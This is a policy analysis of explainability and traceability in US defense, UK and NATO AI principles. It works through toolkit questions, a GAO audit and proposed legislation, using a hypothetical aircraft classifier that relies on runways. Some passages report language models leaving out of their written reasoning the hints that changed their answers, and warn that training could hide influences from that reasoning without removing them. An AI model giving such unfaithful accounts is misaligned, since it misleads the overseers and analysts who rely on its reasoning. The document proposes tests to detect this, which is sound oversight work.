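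| JSP 936, part 1 (2024) | It applies the "understanding" principle to projects | Much of the detail is in internal guidance |

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

The US government defended the word "appropriate" years before it adopted the AI principles. At international talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, other countries wanted to know what it meant by "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The American delegation acknowledged that some might find the word too vague, but argued that the right level depends on what the weapon does, how operators control it, how near civilians are, what could go wrong and what the mission is. New technology may also change what is possible. The Defense Innovation Board quoted this statement and applied similar reasoning to AI in general, which the Defense Department uses for everything from health care to command and control.

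In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence made the related argument that limits set on AI too early would risk being arbitrary and would soon be out of date. It compared AI to electricity. People planning a major system deal with electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use, rather than starting with a debate about whether electricity will make the system unsafe.

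Experience with tests of explanations supports part of this argument. If the Department of Defense had written the deletion score into its 2020 principle, it would have committed itself to a test that works only for some kinds of model and can rank explanation methods differently from the insertion score. The test would also be of little use for the written reasoning of today's language models. Testing guidance is easier to revise than a principle when such details need to change.

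Critics can reply that "appropriate" sets no standard that anyone can check. Suppose the analyst knows how often the aircraft classifier is wrong but not that it relies on runways. One reviewer might consider her understanding appropriate, while another thinks she also needs to know about the runways. The principle gives them no way to settle the disagreement, and a contractor can always side with the more lenient reviewer.

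Parts of the US principle can be checked. An auditor can find out whether a datasheet exists and whether it matches the data. But if understanding is much harder to check than documents, officials may check only the documents, and a false explanation would go undetected.

Flexibility also makes more sense for an explanation's level of detail than for its accuracy. A pilot with seconds to react and an engineer with a week to investigate need different amounts of detail, but neither benefits from being told the wrong cause. NIST's report shows that a principle can cover many kinds of system and still require accurate explanations. The defense principles could also have required accuracy and left the choice of test to later guidance.

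One could object that this would hold machines to a higher standard than people. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgments and concluded that these explanations are largely unreliable, yet armed forces still rely on human analysts. This is a good reason not to demand perfect explanations from AI, but false ones can still do harm. Engineers can also test a network by rerunning it thousands of times on altered pictures, which they cannot do with a person.

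A testable requirement for the aircraft classifier could be fairly simple. Evaluators would take pictures from several regions, hide the parts of each picture cited in the explanation, and measure how often the output changed. Officials could then set a higher passing score for choosing targets than for sorting archive photographs. The standard would vary with the mission, as the defenders of "appropriate" want, and the two reviewers would have a result to check.

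## The procedures and tools that put the principles into practice

Project teams would run a test like that only if their procedures included it. The procedures for the US principles go back to a memorandum that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks sent to the whole department in May 2021.

### From six tenets to 64 lines of effort

Hicks set out six tenets. The department would create a governance structure for oversight and accountability, earn the trust of its warfighters, and apply systems engineering and risk management when developing and buying AI. It would also write responsible AI into the requirements for new systems, work with universities, companies and allies, and build a workforce ready for AI. She put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in charge of coordination.

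The Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the purpose of the tenet on trust as ensuring "fidelity in the AI capability and its use". Fidelity here seems to mean that the system works dependably, not that its explanations agree with the model, so a team could pursue this tenet without examining any explanations.

In June 2022, Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divides the work into 64 "lines of effort", a military term for groups of tasks that serve one purpose. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that year, coordinates them. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, teams across the department are responsible for the lines and add what they produce to a shared toolkit. The Pathway therefore mainly assigns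 officials things to build. Any test of explanations would have to appear in the questions that project teams answer, and the Defense Innovation Unit published the first set of these questions.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit awards prototype contracts to technology companies. In March 2020, a month after the department adopted its principles, the unit began trying them out in its own AI projects. According to Vergun in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, the unit released its responsible AI guidelines on November 15, 2021, after about 18 months of work. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute helped write them.

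The guidelines consist of questions on worksheets for planning, development and deployment. The Defense Innovation Unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* says the vendor, the military partner and the unit's program manager must all address these questions. A spokesperson told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021) that the guidelines, unlike most ethics guidelines, were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action".

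Involving all three parties could help with the aircraft classifier. The vendor knows that the sentences about wings come from a component trained on human descriptions, but may not think this matters. The analyst's unit would care a lot, but may assume that the sentences come from the network. A worksheet that they have to discuss gives the unit a chance to ask where the sentences come from. Somebody still has to think of the question, and the guidelines apply only to the unit's own projects, which are a small part of the department's AI.

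### The Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO announced a toolkit for the whole department on November 14, 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets among its sources, along with NIST's framework for managing AI risk and an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design.

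The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. However, Directive 3000.09 requires weapons projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the ethical principles, and CDAO suggests using the toolkit to do this. CDAO also points out that the paperwork would help a project that later came under scrutiny.

Teams work through questions about a project from the first idea to its retirement. The core is an assessment called SHIELD, named for its six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. In the logging step, the team checks that its documentation is in order and shares lessons with other projects.

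Early on, the team writes "statements of concern", each a sentence or two about a risk or opportunity, with an estimate of its impact and likelihood. It then proposes ways to deal with each one and keeps the list up to date. For the aircraft classifier, a useful statement would be "The network may miss aircraft that are not at an airfield." If someone wrote this at the start, the team would return to it repeatedly in the later stages.

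CDAO labels some questions as gates, which a team should resolve before moving to the next stage. But projects may have to set their own measures and passing scores, because CDAO thinks they know best what suits their case. CDAO plans to add benchmarks for common kinds of model. Until there is one for the aircraft classifier, the people who want to field it may also be the ones who decide whether it is good enough.

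The toolkit also comes with a list of about 70 tools, most of them open source. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* presents them as examples and does not endorse them. CDAO's slides, *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, put explainability tools in a technical group that helps developers and testers assess bias, reliability and safety. They put traceability in a separate group of documents, such as data cards and model cards. The sentence about wings on the analyst's screen doesn't obviously fit either group, because it is not a testing tool or a record of development.

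CDAO gives an example of how a team might turn a principle into a tool. The "governable" principle calls for systems that can detect unintended consequences. A team building software to detect and track objects could address part of this with a tool that estimates how competent the system is to judge a particular case, for instance by flagging inputs unlike its training data. This might not help the aircraft analyst. If the training data included many empty fields, a photograph of aircraft on grass could resemble them closely enough that the tool wouldn't flag it.

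### The aircraft classifier, stage by stage

If the developers of the aircraft classifier used the whole toolkit, they would work through the seven stages listed in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities throughout the Product Life Cycle*: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment, and use.

During intake, the team looks up lessons from earlier projects. If another team had reported that its image classifier relied on backgrounds, the developers would have good reason to check for the same fault. If they find no such lesson, they settle the use case and go on to the next stage.

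In the ideation stage, CDAO wants the requirements to cover a complete set of the situations the team expects. A developer who had talked to analysts might include aircraft parked on grass or dispersed along a highway. CDAO also asks what the team has done to make error rates consistent for edge cases and "imbalanced groups". This question could expose the problem, as a test set of 1,000 pictures shows:

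| Pictures | Number | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on a runway | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Aircraft away from a runway | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Runway without aircraft | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** |

The overall accuracy of 95% looks good, but the network is wrong every time a picture shows an aircraft without a runway or a runway without an aircraft. The team would see this only if it sorted the pictures by whether they showed a runway. If it sorted them by season or type of aircraft, accuracy might be about 95% in every group, and the network would appear consistent.

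As part of the assessment stage, CDAO asks how people collected and labeled the data, whether it represents the conditions of use, and what irregularities it contains. A careful engineer would notice that nearly every aircraft in the collection stands on a runway. If the analyst's unit planned to watch a region where crews park aircraft on grass, the data would also fail to represent the conditions of use. But from the data alone, the team would only have a reason to test the network.

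During development, the team records where the photographs came from, who labeled them and how they were changed. It can also keep a "traceability matrix", a table that tracks model versions and test results. If a contractor supplies the system, the team can use CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* to check whether the contract requirements cover access for auditing the model. An evaluator would need that access to test the explanations.

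At this stage, CDAO asks whether the team has used explainability tools to increase assurance and reduce human error. Using these tools is the most direct way to discover that the model relies on the runway. If an engineer applied RISE, the saliency map would highlight the runway and not the wings. However, a developer could also answer yes by pointing to the explanations the system already displays.

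In the testing stage, CDAO asks whether the team has tested the system against natural and adversarial perturbations. Natural perturbations include haze, glare and slight blurring. The network would probably withstand them, because a runway remains visible through moderate haze. Covering the runway would reveal the problem at once, but a team testing for bad weather might not think to do that. An adversarial test searches for small changes that make the network fail. Those changes must affect whatever the network uses, so they might cluster on the runway, but they often look like faint noise that people cannot interpret.

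CDAO also asks about separate tests of each component and integration tests of how they work together. In separate tests, the network would score 95%, and the explanation component would write fluent sentences about wings. An integration test gives the team its best chance to notice a problem with the explanations, because the network would report an aircraft in the 25 pictures of bare runways and the system would cite wings that are not there. The 25 missed aircraft would not reveal the problem, since the system displays an explanation only when it reports an aircraft.

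A tester who saw a sentence about missing wings might still blame only the explanation component, or assume that both components had mistaken some other shape for wings. To find the cause, the tester would have to cover the runway and run the network again.

Before deployment, the team tests the system in an operational setting and trains its users. CDAO asks how the training will ensure that users understand the system's functionality, limitations and errors, and tells teams to evaluate whether the training worked. But instructors can teach only the limitations they know about. If the operational test took place around ordinary airfields, the instructors would probably tell the analyst that the network is right 95% of the time and looks for wings.

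The team must also decide how it will investigate the root cause of failures. This step is the most likely to reveal that the model relies on runways, because an engineer investigating a missed aircraft has the picture and already knows that something went wrong. The engineer would notice the grass, try other pictures without runways and find the pattern. But somebody must first discover the miss by other means, such as a report from the ground, and by then the analyst may have cleared many other fields.

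Once the system is in use, CDAO expects the team to monitor its performance and watch for changes in the operational context. If the analyst's unit moved to a region where crews often park on grass, accuracy would fall sharply. The team would notice the drop only if people kept checking a sample of pictures by hand, including those in which the network detected nothing.

A team that follows the toolkit carefully would have several chances to find the runway, and a good team probably would find it before deployment. But none of the toolkit's questions guarantees this, because each depends on how the team groups its pictures, chooses its tools or designs its tests.

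Discovering that the network relies on the runway might not correct the explanation either. Suppose the developers add thousands of pictures of aircraft on grass and retrain the network, and it learns to rely on the aircraft's shadows instead. Its accuracy rises to 99%, the statement of concern about airfields is closed, and the model card lists a lower error rate. But the explanation component, which the developers trained separately, still cites wings, so the analyst still receives a false explanation.

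### The toolkit's questions about explanations

Several of CDAO's questions are directly about explanations and users' understanding. For each one, the table shows what a satisfactory answer would establish about the sentence on wings.

| Stage | What CDAO asks | What a satisfactory answer would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | How will the team measure users' understanding? | The team has a method, but its answer key might be the false explanation |
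| Development | Does the system automatically include an explanation with its output? | The explanation appears on the screen |
| Development | Has the team used explainability tools, and how does it track whether people understand the results correctly? | The team has used some tool and checks how people read it |
| Testing | How has the team tested the "understandability of outputs"? | The analyst can follow what the system displays |
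| Testing | Can end users appropriately understand how outputs are produced and what they mean? | The analyst knows what the network uses, if the evaluators know it themselves |

The question about how outputs are produced comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, but CDAO qualifies it with "if applicable" and doesn't suggest how to check the answer. For the misled analyst, the correct answer would be no, but evaluators who used the system's own explanation as the answer key would record a yes.

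The traceability matrix would be a good place to record the missing check: how often the output changes when the team hides the region that the explanation cites. If the figure was 2% for the original network and 3% after retraining, an auditor would see that the explanation was still wrong even though accuracy had improved. The matrix already holds test results for each version, so this would add only one column.

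CDAO's questions about trust have a different weakness. CDAO asks whether the team has measured users' "justified confidence/trust", whether the level is acceptable, and whether it can be increased. "Justified" is the right word, since it excludes trust based on a false explanation. But CDAO doesn't ask whether trust should be lower, as it should be for the aircraft analyst when the wings are clear and there is no runway. It later tells teams to look for more ways to increase adoption. A team under pressure to deliver could easily treat a high trust score as a success.

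### Generative AI and a change of name

On December 11, 2024, CDAO launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a set of assessments and tools for carrying out an earlier departmental memorandum on the technology's risks. The toolkit is for leaders of generative AI projects, who have to design, deploy and use these systems safely.

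Language models make some of the original toolkit's questions too easy to answer. A team whose model writes out its reasoning could truthfully report that every output comes with an explanation, but in the experiments with planted hints, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer. A team could run a similar test on a model that summarizes intelligence reports by giving it the same reports twice, once with an added note that headquarters believes a site is a missile base. If the note changed the conclusion but the written reasoning cited only the reports, the explanation would be unfaithful.

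CDAO has also renamed the toolkit. The toolkit's home page uses "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit", which keeps the old initials, while CDAO's page for prospective users now calls it the AI Assurance Toolkit. An earlier version of that page offered help with "potential risks and ethical considerations", but the current one mentions only risks. This may be more a change of emphasis than of substance, since both versions base the toolkit on the ethical principles. CDAO still describes it as a way for teams to evaluate themselves, so the renaming does not add an outside check on their answers.

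### What became of the XAI program's tools

The XAI program could have supplied the toolkit with ways to test explanations. The collection on the XAITK website includes xaitk-saliency, an open-source package with a version of RISE.

*XAI* (2022), a May notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), describes the goal of DARPA's program as a "portfolio of methods" from which future developers could choose, depending on how they wanted to balance performance and explainability.

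A portfolio suits a research agency, which cannot know what future projects will need. But like CDAO's list of tools, it leaves the choice of method to developers, who can pick one that produces a convincing display over one, such as RISE, that shows what the network uses. Testing offices are in a better position to insist on methods like RISE, because their job is to find faults before the analyst does.

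In July 2025, after the Explainable AI program had ended, the US government's AI Action Plan called for a new DARPA-led effort on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. DARPA can require tests of faithfulness from the start of a new program, which it could not do in its 2016 call for proposals because most of the tests did not yet exist.

### NATO's review board

NATO assigned its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to implement its principles. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The nominees' fields range from engineering and computer science to law and philosophy.

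The board met on February 7, 2023 to start work on a certification standard for companies and institutions across the alliance, due by the end of that year. According to NATO (2023), the standard would include quality controls and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability. That list omits explainability, even though NATO's principle pairs it with traceability. Records are easier to certify than explanations, so a standard that concentrated on traceability could leave explanations like the wing example unchecked.

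Under the board's terms of reference, the people in charge of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. NATO's bodies must also comply with the certification standard once the board issues it. Member countries can use the board's toolkits and advice if they wish. NATO was piloting AI for imagery analysis when work on the standard began. The aircraft classifier would fall under NATO's rules if it were part of one of those pilots, but the rules would not cover the same software in a national intelligence agency unless the country chose to adopt them.

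Since this will be a process standard, its value to the analyst depends on which steps it includes. It could protect her if it included testing explanations against the model and acting on the result. If it only included documenting the explanations and asking users whether they understood them, the classifier could pass.

NATO also instructs the board not to create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. A basic test of the wing explanation would hardly be a barrier, because hiding the highlighted wings in 200 pictures and comparing the outputs takes 400 runs of the network, far fewer than a single RISE map needs.

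## Whether the US principles are applied and enforced

The toolkit helps only if project teams use it and someone notices when they don't. A 2024 Senate report on the annual defense bill included a request for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the Department of Defense carries out and oversees Responsible AI. GAO published its review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026.

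### The 2026 audit

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one specific situation in which it uses AI. Four of the ten had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the AI system's outputs.

The department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026, and the ten in the survey are not a representative sample of them. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The survey shows that these gaps exist in several parts of the department, but not how common they are.

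The gaps are also basic, because an unmonitored system like the aircraft classifier could start failing in a new region without anyone noticing. The example resembles a real AI project, Maven, which the department started in 2017. GAO describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

GAO also found problems in the organization meant to help these teams. By April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the work had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. With so few people, the office could hardly check project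 teams' answers to the toolkit's questions.

CDAO issues guidance, but the military services and agencies have to find the staff and do the work. They also assess their own maturity when they carry out the department's data and AI strategy. In August 2025, the department made CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Directive 3000.09 makes CDAO and the under secretary's office responsible for writing testable requirements for the ethical principles. Having one report to the other might make that easier, but it also gives CDAO less direct access to the department's leaders.

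GAO recommended that CDAO define roles in its forum for Responsible AI issues, decide how often the forum meets, and address its staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. GAO cannot force the department to act. Its recommendations would make project reviews more likely, but reviewers would still need a test that compares the explanations with the model.

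### The January 2026 strategy

The department changed its policy after GAO's survey. On January 9, 2026, it issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for contractors. ("Department of War" is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) One is an AI strategy with a section on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". In the section's heading, the department promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

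According to Defense One (2026), that section makes two main changes. It bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and it requires the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Companies that sell language models often have usage policies that forbid certain applications, and the new language would stop them from applying those policies to lawful military uses. GAO adds that the strategy makes objectivity a primary criterion for choosing models.

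The new section mainly restricts what vendors may do to the department, whereas Responsible AI had previously been mainly about what the department had to do to make its systems trustworthy.

The department's main reason is speed. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the strategy's claim that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". The strategy treats the rate of adoption as one of the decisive measures. The contract language addresses a separate risk, that a company's usage policy could prevent an operation the law permits and that commanders might learn this only when they needed the system.

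Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon responded with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Liang attributes a recent wave of Senate bills on military AI to growing unease about the administration's changes.

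The dispute is partly about whether governments or companies should set the limits. The department can reasonably argue that governments should. But "any lawful use" allows whatever the law doesn't prohibit, and the department's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that it can rewrite.

Another concern is that faster adoption leaves less time to find out how systems behave. Just Security, a website on national security law and policy, warns that operators may struggle to understand how opaque AI systems generate recommendations or to notice when those recommendations are unreliable, especially at greater speed and scale. An explanation could help only if it accurately reflected how the system produced its recommendation.

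Neither change addresses faithfulness. NIST distinguishes accurate decisions from accurate explanations, which implies that a model can give an "objectively truthful" answer and a false reason for it. A buyer who tested only the answers would miss the false reason.

Pressure to sound objective could make explanations worse. If a vendor penalized a model whenever its written reasoning expressed a political view, the penalty might stop the view from influencing the model's answers, or it might only remove the view from the written reasoning, as happened with the shortcuts Google's model used. The department could find out which had happened by changing politically loaded details in the prompt and checking whether the answers changed.

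### Whether the 2020 principles still stand

The January strategy redefined Responsible AI but seems to have left the 2020 ethical principles in place. GAO's audit, published nine months later, still describes Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles, names CDAO as the office that leads on them, and lists no withdrawal among the department's policy changes. The "traceable" principle was therefore still policy in October 2026.

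The practical force of the US principles is uncertain. The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. GovCIO Media reports that the board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The principles come from a secretary's memorandum rather than a statute. Even without waiving the principles themselves, the board could waive the assessments and paperwork that a project would use to show compliance.

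How much this matters depends on what the board waives. Waiving a duplicate form would not harm traceability, but waiving the requirement to keep records of training data would, because the team might be unable to reconstruct those records later.

Directive 3000.09, which makes the "traceable" principle binding for weapons, is also due to change. According to Liang, President Trump signed a memorandum in early June 2026 directing the Pentagon to rewrite it. The new version could drop the requirement that personnel be able to explain a weapon's technology, or add a test of those explanations, which the current version lacks.

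The administration has loosened its AI policy in some ways and tightened it in others. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the June directives with earlier ones. The June memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens, and a separate executive order sets up a voluntary process in which developers submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The review is meant to find flaws early enough to repair them.

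### Tracing a model the department did not build

The "traceable" principle calls for auditable methods, data sources and design procedures. This is reasonable when the department builds a classifier or pays a contractor to build one, but harder to meet for a commercial language model that a company developed for millions of other customers. The company may treat its training data and weights as trade secrets, and the department may know little more about them than the public does.

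According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. The Department of Defense now provides generative AI across the department through its GenAI.mil platform.

Traceability has to be defined more narrowly for a purchased model. The table lists what an auditor might ask for and who would usually have it.

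| Evidence | Who usually has it | How it could help test an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor | It suggests which shortcuts the model may have learned |
| Weights and internal activity | The vendor, unless the contract gives the department access | It can reveal information that the model's written reasoning leaves out |
| Exact version and settings | The vendor and sometimes the department | It allows someone to repeat the run |
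| Prompts, source documents, outputs and users' decisions | The department, if it keeps logs | It allows someone to change an input and compare the answers |

The last two rows are enough for some useful tests. For example, an auditor with the logs could run the missile-base test on a real case by giving the model the same intelligence reports with and without the note from headquarters.

The auditor would need more than one run of each, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the model answers "missile base" 90% of the time with the note and 40% of the time without it. In a single pair of runs, the answers would match 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), and the auditor might conclude that the note had no effect. With 50 runs of each, the auditor could expect 45 "missile base" answers with the note and 20 without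 it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The auditor would then know that the note influenced the model's answers, and could check whether the note appeared in the written reasoning.

The test works without access to the training data or weights, but the department has to plan for the test. The logs must contain the whole prompt, including any instructions the software added without showing the analyst. The vendor must also keep the old version of the model running. If the vendor has replaced it by the time of the audit, the auditor can learn only how the new version behaves.

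An auditor can show that a note mattered by changing the prompt, but has to think of the note first. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text might reveal an influence that nobody suspected, but the vendor would have to run them or give an outside evaluator access to that activity. Auditors could run these tools themselves on a model with downloadable weights, though its developer might still keep the training data secret.

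The department has shown that it will bargain hard over contract terms. It could use that leverage to require vendors to keep old model versions available for audits and to allow tests of the models' internal activity. "Any lawful use" terms define what the department may do with a model but give it no right to learn how the model works.

### The Senate's text on "decision logic"

Congress may put part of the "traceable" principle into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would add a section on autonomous weapons and AI to the US Code.

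Senate Democrats blocked the bill in mid-July to protest the war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that would attach a disputed bill on voter identification. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a July 27 motion to bring the Senate bill up for consideration as the latest action. The bill's provisions are still proposals, and the two chambers would have to agree on a single text before any of them became law.

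The new section has five general requirements, which roughly follow the order of the five ethical principles. The third, which resembles the "traceable" principle, would require the department to develop and deploy these systems in a way that "promotes an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers made it and how it operates. Unlike the principle, it doesn't specify who should have that understanding, and it omits the list of auditable methods, data sources and documents. But because it would be a statute, the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it.

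The two more specific provisions apply "to the maximum extent practicable". Each system would have to give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" for them to understand, oversee and control its behavior. It would also have to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". Those records would have to be good enough for reviewers to determine after an engagement whether the department had followed the section's overall policy, which includes the law of war and the rules of engagement.

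The committee seems to have taken this language from another proposal. A bill on the govinfo website has nearly the same clause but requires only "relevant" target selection data. Liang notes that the committee's text draws mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and also uses large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

The bill defines terms such as "target validation" but not "decision logic", so it is unclear what a contractor would have to record. Suppose a weapon uses the aircraft network to choose targets, and it strikes a civilian truck on an otherwise empty runway. At least four kinds of record might count as its decision logic, or as part of it:

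| Record | Is it true to the network? | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's rule: select a target if the aircraft score is above 0.8 | Yes, but it leaves out how the network produced the score | The weapon followed its rule |
| Every number that the network computed | Yes | Very little without further analysis |
| The sentence that the operator saw: "swept wings detected" | No | What the operator believed, but not why the network was wrong |
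| The picture and the exact version of the network | It is not an explanation | The real cause, if an engineer covers the runway and runs the network again |

A reviewer who had only the sentence would probably conclude that the network had misclassified the truck as an aircraft. The contractor might then add pictures of trucks to the training data, and the weapon would still be dangerous near any runway.

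There is a good argument that the bill would require a faithful record. The records it requires must support a real review, and a false account of why the weapon fired could mislead the reviewers. Operators must also receive enough information to understand the system, and a false explanation would prevent them from understanding it. A court or inspector who read the provisions in light of their purpose could reject the sentence about wings.

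A contractor could also use the text to resist that reading. It could record the rule about scores above 0.8, which is accurate and might be enough to establish whether the operator and the weapon followed the rules of engagement. It could argue that a faithful account of a large neural network is not practicable. And if it did record the sentence about wings, none of the bill's tests would require anyone to compare that sentence with the network. The tests cover cybersecurity, realistic operations, unexpected behavior and whether trained operators can readily understand the interface.

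The bill would probably require records that make a faithful explanation possible, but not the explanation itself. "Target selection data" should cover the picture. If the department's regulations also defined "decision logic" to include the model's exact version and settings, engineers could rerun the decision after an accident. They could do the same for a language model that recommended a target. Otherwise, the language model's written reasoning could be filed as its "logic", which would be easy but unreliable.

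### Which systems the bill would cover

The new section would apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting, for instance by helping to confirm that a target is valid. It would cover the aircraft classifier if the classifier's reports fed into a decision to attack an airfield, but not if analysts used it only to count aircraft. Even if the reports were used for targeting, a contractor might argue that the classifier is exempt, because the bill's exceptions include systems "that are not weapon systems". This exception conflicts with the bill's statement that it covers AI used in targeting, and Congress would need to clarify which provision prevails.

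The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, directing it to update Directive 3000.09 while considering many of the same issues. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the revised directive would have to cover mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls a "big change". The directive could then cover software like the analyst's, which makes recommendations for people to act on but never fires a weapon.

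Other parts of the Senate bill would help the department learn about purchased models. Large AI contractors would have to report "materially concerning model behavior", including deception, and any tampering with training data. They would have to report an acute national security risk within 72 hours. These duties would also apply when a contractor used another company's model. The reports might reveal some dangerous faults, but a vendor would probably not report a routine explanation that left out one of the model's reasons.

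The bill would also create a central collection of reports on incidents and near misses, modeled on safety reporting in aviation. This could help expose false explanations, because a pattern that looks like bad luck in one unit may be obvious across several. If three units reported false alarms over bare runways, an engineer would have a reason to cover the runway and test the network.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions. The office would have more systems to test, but Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

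Two stand-alone bills take different approaches. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would cover AI that supports lethal targeting, including target recommendations. Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system had logs good enough for investigations and documents describing its known limitations and ways of failing. Those documents would include the aircraft classifier's dependence on runways only if someone had already discovered it.

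A House bill would instead require commanders to check the system's conclusions. For the first five years after it became law, they would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would protect against a false explanation even if nobody detected it, since a second source would show no aircraft on the bare runway. But the requirement would only apply to targets the AI had generated, so nobody would have to recheck the grass field where the network had missed the aircraft.
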